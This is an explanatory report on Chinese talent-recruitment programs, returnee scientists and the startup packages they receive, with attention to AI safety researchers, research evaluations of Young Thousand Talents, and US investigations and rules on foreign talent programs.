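# Talent Programs and Startup Packages for AI Safety Researchers Returning to China

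## Talent programs, startup packages and returnees explained

In Chinese science policy, a talent program is a government scheme that gives selected researchers money and a title, usually on condition that they take a post in China. The central government has run such schemes since the 1990s. Provinces and cities run their own, and many of them target Chinese scientists who trained or worked abroad. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports more than 200 recruitment programs in *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. In *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System*, Cao, Baas and colleagues (2019) give a rough total of 16,000 or more scientists and technology entrepreneurs recruited through the national return programs by 2018. The recruits included computer scientists, and some researchers who returned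 from the West now lead university groups in AI safety.

### Three layers of money

A returning scientist can draw on a national grant, a supplement from the province or city, and a startup package from the university. The main national grant for early-career researchers is now the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), or Overseas Young Scientists Fund for short, worth 1 to 3 million yuan over three years. It comes from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main public funder of basic research. City supplements are usually smaller. Under the 2026 terms of Shanghai's Pujiang scheme, a returnee doing natural science at a local university or institute can get a flat 300,000 yuan (*关于发布2026年度上海市白玉兰人才计划浦江项目申请指南的通知*, 2026). The startup package covers a new professor's research money, laboratory space, student places, salary and housing.

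Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Call for Applications 2026 NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund Program (Overseas)* (2026) shows how the layers of support fit together in one offer, although it recruits for the China-UK Low Carbon College in Shanghai, which has nothing to do with AI. The university promises to at least match the national grant, so a winner with 2 million yuan from the NSFC starts with at least 4 million for research. The offer also includes furnished housing, a relocation payment and priority in admitting doctoral students. The college reports that its 26 full-time faculty members account for six selections under a national program for overseas talent and 22 under Shanghai's equivalent. Because those selections total 28, at least two people have held both, unless some of the winners have since left.

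Adding up the maximum from every notice overstates what a typical hire receives, because researchers cannot always combine the layers of support. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于开展2026年上海市东方英才计划拔尖、青年项目科技平台申报评审工作的通知* (2026) bars anyone already selected for a national talent program from applying to two tracks of the city's Oriental Talent Program, one of them for young researchers. The NSFC lets a scientist hold only one national program of a given level.

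### Host institutions and talent titles

A scientist must apply for the national grant through a host institution, meaning a Chinese university or institute registered with the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Under the foundation's official guide, *国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目指南* (2026), the candidate first signs an employment contract or a letter of intent with the host, then fills in the application and sends it to the host. The host checks it, vouches that the material is genuine and complete, and submits it. A winner must then give up any job abroad and work full-time in China for at least three years.

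This makes universities recruiters for a national competition. Applicants have to find an employer first, so they have usually begun discussing laboratory space and housing before any national reviewer sees the application. *诚邀全球英才!欢迎依托清华大学深圳国际研究生院申报2026年度海外优青!*, a call from Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen (Tsinghua SIGS), lists a contact person for each discipline and puts artificial intelligence first among the fields it wants in information technology. *大连理工大学盘锦校区诚邀海内外英才申报2026年海外优青项目* (2026), from Dalian University of Technology's Panjin campus, offers candidates one-to-one coaching on the application. It also offers a professorship and enough positions to form a research group on arrival: four doctoral places over the first three years, and permission to hire an associate professor, two assistant professors and six postdocs.

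Besides money, winners receive a talent title, known in Chinese slang as a "hat". *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, by Huang, Cheng and colleagues, describes the benefits of the title under the Young Thousand Talents program, the earlier national scheme for early-career scientists. The government paid a bonus and startup funds, and the university added a further bonus, more research money and a larger quota of doctoral students. Scientists who moved to China without the title got markedly less. This gap in support has probably narrowed. Huang and colleagues found that the titleholders' lead in publications and citations shrank in later cohorts, possibly because universities had set up parallel programs with generous packages for people the national program had not picked. They also suggest that the later cohorts had had fewer years to pull ahead.

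Universities compete for titleholders partly because they bring outside money and partly because titles are easy to count. The low-carbon college in Shanghai tells applicants that talent programs cover 87 percent of its faculty, alongside a list of its grants and journal papers. Titles also attract further funds. The South China Morning Post's *China's drive for tech progress stifled by 'title-driven' research approach* reports that a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua warned that the way funders hand out grants was still distorting the research environment. An opinion article, Caixin Global's *Chinese Universities' System for Attracting Talent Has Warped Scholastic Incentives* (2019), describes an earlier attempt to address the problem, rules that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2018 to weaken the influence of titles on hiring and wages. The article complains that age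 limits on titles push young scholars toward short projects with quick returns. Judging by universities' advertisements in 2026, titles still matter despite the 2018 rules.

### Tenure track and the state payroll

The older kind of academic job in China is a permanent, publicly funded post within the state establishment (*bianzhi*). *The tenure track employment system in colleges and universities in China* (Wang and Wang, 2024) describes how universities have introduced a version of the American tenure track since the 1990s. New faculty sign fixed-term contracts and must win promotion within a set period, a rule Chinese academics call "up or out". Some universities make this harsher by hiring several people to compete for one position, according to the news outlet Sixth Tone. Zou (2025) reports in *'Up-or-out' rule ebbs at universities* that the promotion targets are mainly papers and grants,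 and that those who miss them face dismissal, demotion or a transfer.

The two systems can overlap. The Shanghai college offers its recruits a post that is both on the establishment and on the tenure track, so a candidate can't judge how secure the job is from the payroll category alone. Some universities now offer job security as part of the package. Zou cites the Ocean University of China in Qingdao, which promised in August 2025 that recruits to its high-level talent program would become professors on the establishment with no up-or-out rule. A year later, according to Times Higher Education's *'An earthquake in Chinese academia'* (2026), Tongji University in Shanghai ended permanent tenure. Even its tenured professors will face a full assessment every six years, and those who fail could have their pay cut or be dismissed. A returnee comparing offers at the end of 2026 therefore has to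 ask what "tenured" means at each university.

### Who counts as a returnee

In faculty hiring, a returnee is a researcher from China who trained or worked abroad and then took a full-time post in China. Nobody keeps a register of returnees, so every published figure relies on a proxy, and the totals differ by orders of magnitude depending on the proxy used.

Official definitions of a returnee are the loosest. The Nanjing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *南京市支持海外留学人员发展实施细则* (2026) extends the city's support for overseas-educated people to anyone with a foreign bachelor's degree, and to graduates of Chinese universities who spent a year abroad studying or as a visiting scholar or postdoc. Studies of scientists mostly identify returnees by changes of address in publication records. Cao and colleagues counted authors who published from a US address and next from a Chinese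 one. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, required a Chinese surname, a first paper from a US address, and later papers with a Chinese address and no US one.

| Who counts | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students back from abroad, all degree levels | 2017 | 480,900 | Education Ministry figures in Cao and colleagues |
| Authors newly publishing from China after a US address | 2017 | 4,569 | Cao and colleagues |
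| Authors with Chinese surnames who began in the US and dropped their US address | 2017 | 914 | Xie and colleagues |
| The same, in engineering and computer science only | 2017 | 175 | Xie and colleagues |
| Scientists selected for the Young Thousand Talents | all years to 2018 | 3,535 | Cao and colleagues |

The two publication counts for the same year differ by a factor of five, and visiting scholars must be part of the reason. A researcher from Wuhan who spends a year in Michigan, publishes from there and goes home counts as a new arrival from the United States under the looser rule, but not under the stricter one, because their first paper came from China. The stricter rule also excludes clear returnees, such as someone who published as an undergraduate in Beijing before taking an American doctorate. That could be a serious omission in AI, where undergraduates often publish.

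A foreign doctorate is another possible test. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linked American dissertations to their writers' later papers. They found that 25 percent of science and engineering PhDs who stayed active in research had left the United States within 15 years. For dissertations related to AI, the share was between 20 and 30 percent. Among the most recent graduates who moved to East or South Asia, 40 percent went to China. These figures cover graduates of all nationalities, including Americans, and miss anyone who stopped publishing, for example after joining a company. They also leave out scientists who earned their doctorate in China and then worked abroad as postdocs, even though these scientists can apply for the national grant for returnees.

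Return rates vary widely among Chinese who study abroad. From Education Ministry data, Cao and colleagues calculated that 83.7 percent of those who had finished their studies abroad by 2017 had returned to China. In the same article, they cite US survey data showing that 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2005 were still in the United States ten years later. Both figures can be true because most returning students hold bachelor's or master's degrees.

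Identifying returnees by program selection gives the cleanest list of names, but also the narrowest. It leaves out everyone who came back without a program title, and it can include people who never came. For example, a study summarized by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions compared 399 early Young Thousand Talents winners who moved to China with 73 who turned the offer down. AI safety is such a small field that aggregate counts are not much use, and the only workable method is to examine researchers' careers one at a time.

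### AI safety, alignment and *anquan*

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse and from systems that escape human control. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system's goals and behavior match what people intend. Examples include training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers and studying how people could supervise a system more capable than themselves.

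Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, separates the two senses. Safety concerns broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse. Security concerns attacks on AI systems, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Some work belongs to both, such as defending a model against inputs designed to fool it.

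In official Chinese usage, "AI safety" also covers political content control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites standards from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as evidence that the state's idea of AI safety serves the Communist Party's political goals. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that China is increasingly writing political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI, as part of its safety and security frameworks. The national standards committee's priorities for 2026, reproduced in the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*, list the safety of AI agents alongside data security and the protection of personal information. Even the meaning of "loss of control", a phrase Xi Jinping used in a speech in July 2026, is uncertain. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode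 of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host considered the suspicion that it means loss of social control and judged that reading incomplete, though not wrong.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a professor whose university profile lists AI *anquan* as a specialty might study deception by language models or build filters for banned topics. A count of AI safety faculty based on the word would include both, along with much of the faculty in China's cybersecurity departments.

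Concordia AI instead identified research groups by counting papers on the safety of large models and of AI models for science. It looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, and listed every group with at least one such author on three or more papers. In May 2024 the list had 11 groups, most of them in universities, down from 13 in October 2023. It shrank because Concordia had tightened its criteria, even though the monthly number of papers had risen from about six to nearly 15. By mid-2026 output had reached 50 to 60 papers a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution, so far more groups would presumably meet the same three-paper threshold now.

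Paper counts also have gaps. Concordia left out safety research on smaller models, which includes much of the work on how models function internally. But counting papers does guard against judging a group by its name. One of the 11 groups was the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which a reader would have taken for a cybersecurity lab from its English name. No rule can draw the line perfectly when a single piece of work falls on both sides. For example, FLAMES, an alignment test built by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, checks models for ordinary harmlessness and also for Chinese values such as harmony.

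### What the record can show about a named person

Researchers studying the Young Thousand Talents program could use public lists of winners. *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* takes its names from announcement websites covering 2011 to 2018, with 2014 missing. Since US investigators began examining the talent programs, winners' names have often not been published. Universities tend to give totals instead, as the Shanghai college does with its six national and 22 municipal selections.

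Only a statement by a professor or the employing university is sound evidence that the professor won a talent program grant. For example, a computer scientist who left a California postdoc at 32 for an assistant professorship in Beijing fits the profile of an applicant. Without such a statement, though, that person may have won the grant, been rejected, or never applied, and the public CV can look the same in each case.

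## Thousand Talents and its program for young scientists, 2008 to 2018

China began sending students and scholars abroad in large numbers in 1978, and for decades most of the best-trained among them did not come back. Deng Xiaoping, who set the policy, did not consider this a brain drain as long as a tenth of them returned, according to Cao and colleagues. But more than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned US science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), a research brief by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI).

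Later Chinese graduates of American doctoral programs have left at a somewhat higher rate. Cao and colleagues cite a five-year stay rate of 85 percent for Chinese citizens who graduated in 2010. A 2025 report by the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) puts the rate at 83 percent for the classes of 2017 to 2019. NCSES estimates that 13,150 of the roughly 15,800 Chinese graduates in those classes were living in the United States in 2023, after 15 years of heavily funded recruitment by China. The rate was 73 percent for graduates from all foreign countries and 50 percent for South Koreans. Part of the Chinese decline may be an artifact, because NCSES warns that estimates from before 2011 use different source data.

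### The senior program and its part-time track

The Chinese government was already paying to attract scientists home before 2008. From the mid-1990s the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the largest state research organization, offered returnees packages of up to 2 million yuan. In 1998 the Education Ministry added the Changjiang Scholars program, which pays for endowed professorships. But the scientists the government most wanted often stayed abroad. *Skilled flows and selectivity of Chinese scientists at global leading universities*, a study of moves between 1998 and 2006, found that returning scientists were on average weaker than those who stayed abroad.

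The Communist Party's leaders then gave the task to the Organization Department, which manages the Party's personnel. Its director, Li Yuanchao, set up Thousand Talents in 2008 (Zweig, Kang and Wang, *The Best are yet to Come*, 2020). Recruits received a bonus of 1 million yuan and a salary meant to reflect their earnings abroad. The program also dealt with residence permits, jobs for spouses and schools for children. At first every recruit had to spend at least six months a year in China. Too few people applied on those terms, so Li accepted a part-time option.

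The terms below come from the detailed rules for young scientists (*青年海外高层次人才引进工作细则*), the rules for the part-time track (*“千人计划”短期项目实施细则*) and a guide for researchers in Shenzhen (*主要人才项目简介*). The minimum stay for full-time recruits had risen to nine months a year by the time of the guide.

| Track | Usual age limit | Time in China | Central payment to the recruit | Central research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
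| Thousand Talents, full-time | 55 | 9 months a year for at least 3 years | 1 million yuan | 3 to 5 million yuan, for scientists not of Chinese descent |
| Thousand Talents, part-time | 55 | 2 months a year for at least 3 years | 500,000 yuan | None listed |
| Young Thousand Talents | 40 | Full-time, for at least 3 years | 500,000 yuan | 1 to 3 million yuan |

Candidates for the senior tracks normally needed a foreign doctorate and a post equivalent to full professor, or a senior position in a well-known company. Part-time recruits' contracts with their Chinese hosts had to specify who owned the intellectual property. These recruits usually had a second employer abroad. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* notes that such arrangements later drew the attention of the US Justice Department.

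The part-time track was officially a supplement to the full-time one, but it drew most of the participants, at least among academics. Of the 501 people who had joined by the summer of 2011, about 375 were academics and researchers, and roughly 275 of those were part-time, according to Zweig and colleagues. They also count 1,723 scientists and academics selected by 2013. Cao and colleagues, who tabulated the national programs up to 2018, give no total for the senior program.

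Zweig and colleagues also tested whether the part-timers were better scientists. They collected CVs of Thousand Talents and Changjiang recruits from around 2012 and compared their h-indexes, a measure that rises with the number of well-cited papers a person has written. Part-time Thousand Talents recruits had an h-index nearly 80 percent higher than full-time Changjiang scholars of similar age in similar fields. Full-time Thousand Talents recruits scored no higher than the Changjiang group. The strongest researchers were willing to work in China for a few months a year but kept their jobs abroad.

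Some of that gap may reflect differences between the jobs more than between the researchers, since someone who keeps a laboratory in California also keeps its collaborators and avoids Chinese university administration. Zweig and colleagues blame China's research culture. One recruit at the Chinese Academy of Sciences told them that 30 to 40 percent of a grant evaluation depended on relationships, which put recent arrivals at a disadvantage. At a 2012 meeting with Li, a university president also complained that the large salaries and bonuses demoralized locally trained staff.

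### Young Thousand Talents

The branch for early-career scientists, set up in 2010, had no part-time option. It was open to researchers in natural science and engineering who held a formal position at a well-known university, institute or company laboratory abroad and had at least three years of research experience there. Reviewers could waive the three years for exceptional people, including new doctoral graduates. By 2016 applicants could hold a Chinese doctorate, but *2016 年“千人计划”青年项目申报工作须知* (2016), that year's application notice, allowed the waiver only for those with a foreign doctorate. Candidates already back in China could apply within a year of returning.

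Scientists applied through a host institution that had already agreed to take them on, as they do today for the NSFC's Overseas Young Scientists Fund. The application included up to five representative works and three recommendation letters from experts overseas. A host that vetted carelessly could receive a warning or lose the right to apply. Experts reviewed the applications in writing, interviewed candidates, and set each research grant between 1 and 3 million yuan according to field and ability. After a public notice period in which anyone could object, a government working group approved the list of selected candidates.

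Universities added their own money to the national grants. Wuhan University's *Thousand Talents Program for Distinguished Young Scholars* offered to match the national research grant up to its full amount. It also offered a salary of 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year and a possible professorship. Together, the grant and the match could give a postdoc in their mid-thirties up to 6 million yuan to start a group.

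The recruits were stronger than the people Chinese departments had been hiring. Jia and Fleisher's *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (2020) found that the program improved both the educational background and the research output of new hires in China's top mathematics departments, mostly within the C9, a league of nine elite universities. The share of C9 hires with doctorates from the world's top 50 overseas mathematics departments rose nearly fourfold. The program cost less than 0.5 percent of China's academic research budget, according to Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*.

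### Who accepted and who declined

Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published the best-known evaluation of the young scientists' program in *Science* in 2023. They studied its first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, and began by comparing the winners who moved to China with 73 who turned the offer down. Axios and Physics World both give the number who moved as 339. The figure of 399 from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions is therefore probably a slip. The center's summary gives these figures for the two groups at the time of the offer:

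| | Moved to China | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Output rank among early-career US scientists with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

Those who moved were strong young scientists, and more than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 science and engineering programs. They fell short of the study's top tier, the top 10 percent by output. But the difference in papers, about one every two years, is small next to the difference in jobs. Nearly everyone who declined already had a faculty position and grants, while most of those who accepted were postdocs or research fellows. HKU Business School (2023), where Wang teaches, describes the offer as most attractive to people who had the potential to lead a research program but could not pay for one overseas.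 SCMP's *China’s return incentive scheme lures young scientists* reports that top researchers who stayed also preferred having less "administrative intervention" in the West.

The comparison therefore reflects scientists' circumstances as well as their ability. A scientist who has just been hired as a professor in the United States has more to give up than an equally good one whose postdoc is about to end. The group that declined, only 73 people, is too small to show much about the separate effect of each.

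### What happened to their output

Shi and colleagues then compared each recruit's work after moving with that of a scientist who had stayed in academia abroad. The two had doctorates in the same field from the same university at around the same time, and similar early records of papers and citations. Over the seven years after the move, recruits published 27 percent more papers than these peers, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They had slightly fewer first-author papers but 144 percent more last-author papers.

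In most laboratory sciences, a paper's first author did the bulk of the work and its last author runs the group. A postdoc in Boston who moves to Shanghai and gets a laboratory goes from first author to last, as the new students become the first authors. The shift toward last authorship is therefore good evidence that recruits had become heads of research groups while many of their peers still worked in someone else's. This outcome was not certain, because the program's rules encouraged hosts to place recruits in teams led by senior scientists.

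Last authorship is weaker evidence of intellectual independence, because the head of a larger group collects more last-author papers, whoever had the ideas. When Shi and colleagues controlled for funding and team size, their estimate of recruits' last-author output fell from 2.4 times that of their peers to 1.4 times. Greater resources therefore statistically account for about 70 percent of the excess. The lead in total papers also shrank considerably.

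The program mostly gave scientists money and students, so the 40 percent that remains after controlling for them is not the program's true effect. The controls show how the program worked, and they suggest that a similar scientist with similar support in Europe or the United States would have closed much of the gap.

Selection is harder to account for, because matching on publications can't capture what reviewers learned from an interview, a research plan and three letters when they were choosing people for their potential to lead. Scientists who badly wanted their own laboratory were also more likely to accept. Both kinds of selection would make recruits look better than their matched peers even if the grant had no effect. The obvious remedy is to compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed, but as Cao and colleagues point out, that requires personnel data on the unsuccessful applicants.

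*Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* compares titleholders with scientists who also moved to China but had no title. Since both groups moved, any difference should reflect the title and its money more than the relocation. Huang and colleagues found that titleholders published about one more paper a year than matched returnees without the title and received 18 percent more citations. The publication lead took time to appear because new arrivals were busy hiring and buying equipment, but it reached about three papers a year by the sixth year.

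The citation advantage held up under two other matching methods. The advantage in publications fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 papers a year, so its size depends heavily on the method. The main method matched only about 555 of 1,563 titleholders, partly because the best titleholders had no close equivalent among the other returnees. The paper acknowledges that differences in ability that don't show up in publications could remain.

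Other studies of the program disagree even about the direction of its effect. *The research productivity of Chinese academic returnees from the Global West* (Marini and Yang, 2021) found that recruits published significantly more after returning. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) cites a 2022 study in which recruits' output fell by 30 percent. A draft of *Bootstrapping Science* (Draca, Ash and colleagues, 2021) reported a large boost, but a new draft seven months later (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reported an initial drop followed by a full recovery, with no net effect over six years.

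Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A scientist can publish less than before the move and still publish more than a peer abroad whose output fell further. The length of follow-up also matters, because a study that stops after three years mostly measures the disruption of the move. Still, the result changed so much between drafts that the 27 percent figure warrants caution. The growth in last-author papers deserves more confidence because it is much larger and fits what the program paid for.

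### What returnees did for their colleagues

*Brain Circulation and Knowledge Creation*, a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, studies how returnees affect the scientists around them. It draws on more than 600,000 papers published between 2003 and 2022 in highly selective journals of chemistry, physics and the life sciences, plus several general science journals. It defines a returnee as a scientist with an ethnically Chinese name whose affiliation shifted from overseas to China. SCCEI reports that, by this definition, annual arrivals rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 scientists returned in total, more than half of them from the United States.

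These figures cover all returnees who published in elite journals, with or without a talent title, so the rise doesn't measure what the programs achieved. China's universities were also growing richer over the same period, and the share of papers in these journals with an author based in China rose from about 4 percent to 27 percent.

To separate a returnee's effect on coauthors from the general benefit of working internationally, Ru and colleagues studied scientists in China who already had foreign coauthors when they wrote their first paper with a returnee. These scientists' research quality, a score based on citations and adjusted for the number of authors, rose by about 8 percent in the year of the joint paper and about 15 percent three years later. Scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign coauthor seemed to gain too. At a typical institution, one more returnee was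 associated with a 17 percent higher quality score among them.

The coauthor result is the more convincing of the two, though returnees choose whom they work with and may pick people who are already improving. The 17 percent figure is more vulnerable to selection effects. Ru and colleagues accounted for how strong an institution already was, but an improving department will attract returnees and also get better for other reasons, such as new buildings or better students. However, in a 2021 draft, Draca and colleagues found that local scientists produced around 2 percent less research after a recruit from the young scientists' program arrived. Both findings could be right, because quantity and citations are different measures, but it remains unclear whether colleagues benefit.

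The results also varied by field. In chemistry, the likelihood of returning rose by about 5 percentage points for the stronger half of Chinese scientists in the United States, relative to the weaker half, between 2003 and 2022. That accounts for almost all of the 3-point shift across the fields combined. Returning chemists later outperformed similar scientists who stayed in the United States. Returning physicists did slightly better than Chinese peers who stayed but worse than non-Chinese ones, and returning life scientists fell behind. The gains to colleagues were concentrated in chemistry and physics.

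Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found some of their largest gains in the life sciences. They counted papers by selected recruits, while the other study measured all returnees' citations in elite journals. A well-funded biologist in Wuhan might easily publish more papers than a peer in San Diego but fewer in the top journals. Using only elite journals also leaves out scientists who never published in one again after coming home, which probably makes the results look better than they were in every field.

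### How far this applies to AI safety

Ru and colleagues' study covers only journals in fields other than computer science, and AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. Shi and colleagues studied a program that was open to computer scientists, but none of the results reported by field are for computer science alone. Recruits outperformed in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, while Axios reports no such effect in mathematics and theoretical physics. Neither study directly addresses AI safety.

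The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, whose data include computer scientists. They found that titleholders gained more in experimental fields, in which they include computer science, biology, chemistry and materials science, than in mathematics. If resources explain most of the benefit, a generous package should help a group that trains and tests large models, which needs computing and many students, more than it helps someone proving theorems about how people could supervise more capable systems. This is an argument by analogy from scientists recruited by 2018, when few people anywhere worked on the safety of large language models.

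Huang and colleagues also found that scientists who changed topic tended to do worse, while those who worked with new collaborators and institutions tended to do better. This held across titleholders and the scientists they were compared with, and it is relevant to returnees who took up safety research only after coming home. Scientists who changed topic completely had about 80 percent lower odds of above-median citations over the next five years, and about 20 percent lower odds of above-median output. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of an established reputation and recommend a longer tenure clock for people who switch. The effect may be smaller in a field as new as AI safety, where few people had an established reputation to compete with.

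## US investigations and rules on Chinese talent programs, 2018 to 2024

Most academics who joined Thousand Talents in its early years took the part-time option and kept a job abroad. US officials came to see this arrangement as a way for China to draw on laboratories funded by American taxpayers. From 2018, the Justice Department prosecuted some participants, and the National Institutes of Health investigated hundreds of scientists. In 2022, Congress barred researchers with certain foreign contracts from receiving federal research money.

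### What the government objected to

Taking part in a Chinese talent program was not a crime (The Fiji Times, *Ex-Harvard professor sentenced to 6 months house arrest*). The government mostly objected to what scientists failed to disclose. Professors applying for federal grants have to list their other jobs and research money so the funder can tell how much time they have and whether someone else is already paying for the same work. *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021) describes undisclosed foreign jobs, talent awards and grants among scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where Lauer oversaw grants to outside researchers. In some cases, the agency had paid for duplicate projects as a result.

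The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also raised concerns about Thousand Talents contracts in its 2019 report, *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*. Some contracts gave the Chinese institution rights to the recruit's inventions, forbade the recruit to disclose the terms, or required Chinese permission to end the agreement. An American university normally owns what its professors invent with federal money, so a professor whose Chinese contract also covered inventions could promise the same patent to both employers.

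Nobody knows how common nondisclosure was. ProPublica found more than 20 professors in the Thousand Talents program who seemed not to have fully reported their work in China to their US universities or to NIH, according to Defense One's *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China* (2020).

### The China Initiative in court

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in the fall of 2018 to pursue economic espionage, and he said China was exploiting universities, among other targets. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) cites MIT Technology Review's count of 77 cases under the initiative. About two dozen academic scientists were charged, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

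The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, an American with no Chinese ancestry who had chaired Harvard's chemistry department. His three-year Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology provided up to $50,000 a month in salary, up to $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*. His Harvard group received more than $15 million in federal grants between 2008 and 2019. Chemistry World reports that Lieber agreed to work for the Wuhan university at least nine months a year and to publish papers and apply for patents in its name.

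In December 2021 a jury found Lieber guilty of lying to federal authorities about these ties, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. Prosecutors asked for 90 days in prison, but the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine, according to IRS (2023). Lieber was not charged with stealing trade secrets, and the jury did not decide whether any invention from Harvard had gone to Wuhan.

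Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding ties to China when he applied for an Energy Department grant. They dropped the charges before trial a year later, saying they could no longer meet their burden of proof. Energy Department officials had told them that the application had not required Chen to list the positions in question. The case against him depended on what a form had asked for, unlike the case against Lieber, who gave false answers when investigators asked him directly about Thousand Talents.

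Other academic cases also failed. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that investigators had found little, if any, evidence of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. The Justice Department ended the Initiative on February 23, 2022, and moved to a broader strategy against threats from several countries. When a 2024 bill proposed reviving it, Asia Times reported the objection that people would think the department held Americans of Chinese descent to a different standard.

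### The NIH inquiries

Far more scientists lost their jobs through NIH's inquiries than faced charges under the China Initiative. The agency began looking into foreign ties in 2016. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) dates the wider campaign to August 20, 2018, when NIH director Francis Collins wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, the disclosed cases covered 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90 percent involved money or activities in China.

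A later summary by NIH covers 271 cases:

| Finding or outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed affiliation | 237 | 87.5% |
| Undisclosed grant support | 198 | 73.1% |
| Undisclosed talent award | 140 | 51.7% |
| No violation found | 8 | 3.0% |
| Removed from grants | 177 | 65.3% |
| Termination or resignation | 121 | 44.6% |

A June update from NIH (2026) changes these figures only slightly and lists 26 reviews as still open. NIH found an undisclosed talent award in only about half of its cases, so the inquiries reached well beyond the talent programs. The findings are the agency's own, and most never went before a court. Defense One reported that by March 2020 NIH had referred 27 of 180 suspected scientists for federal investigation. For most of the others, their university decided what happened to their jobs, knowing that NIH could cut off their grants.

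In 2024, NIH tried to repair the damage, and its director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*. That June, an advisory panel to the Department of Homeland Security concluded that the China Initiative and the scrutiny around it had chilled research, according to JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger*.

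### Visas and disclosure forms

President Trump's Proclamation 10043, issued in May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they have studied at, worked for or received funding from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Undergraduates are exempt. The government did not publish a list of these institutions, so graduates of technical universities with defense ties had to apply for a visa to find out whether they were barred. The proclamation probably reduced the number of future returnees by keeping some students out of American doctoral programs.

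In January 2021, the presidential memorandum NSPM-33 directed all federal research funders to require applicants to disclose foreign positions, outside research support and any part in a foreign government's talent program. It also directed agencies to standardize their forms, which addressed the weakness that the Chen case exposed a year later. The National Science Foundation, which funds much academic computer science, adopted the common forms in 2024. These rules mattered more to AI researchers than the NIH inquiries did, since few AI researchers depend on medical grants.

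### The CHIPS Act's definition

Disclosure rules let a professor hold a Chinese post as long as the funder knew about it. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 prohibited some arrangements outright. Its section 10638 defines a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" as an arrangement that meets both parts of a two-part test.

The first part concerns the bargain. A foreign government, or an organization based in or funded by a foreign country, gives the researcher something of value. Salary counts, and so do research funding, honorific titles and career advancement. In exchange, the researcher accepts at least one of these conditions:

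- transferring intellectual property or nonpublic information without authorization, if a US organization owns it or a federal award paid for it
- an obligation to recruit other researchers or trainees
- taking a job or setting up a laboratory or company abroad in breach of a federal award's terms
- a contract that the researcher can end only in extraordinary circumstances
- work that limits the researcher's capacity to carry out a federal award or substantially duplicates it
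- an obligation to apply for and win money from the foreign government's funding agencies, with the foreign organization as recipient
- an obligation to leave the US institution or funder out of acknowledgments, against its rules
- an obligation to hide the arrangement from the US employer or funder
- a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks the award's terms

Under the second part, the sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Iran, North Korea or Russia), an organization based in one, or an institution or program on certain Defense Department lists.

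The Act gave agencies two years to put the ban into practice. Lead researchers named in a grant proposal must certify that they are not party to such a program, and recertify every year while the award lasts. They can still publish, attend international conferences and write recommendation letters for foreign students, unless a listed institution or program funds, organizes or manages the activity.

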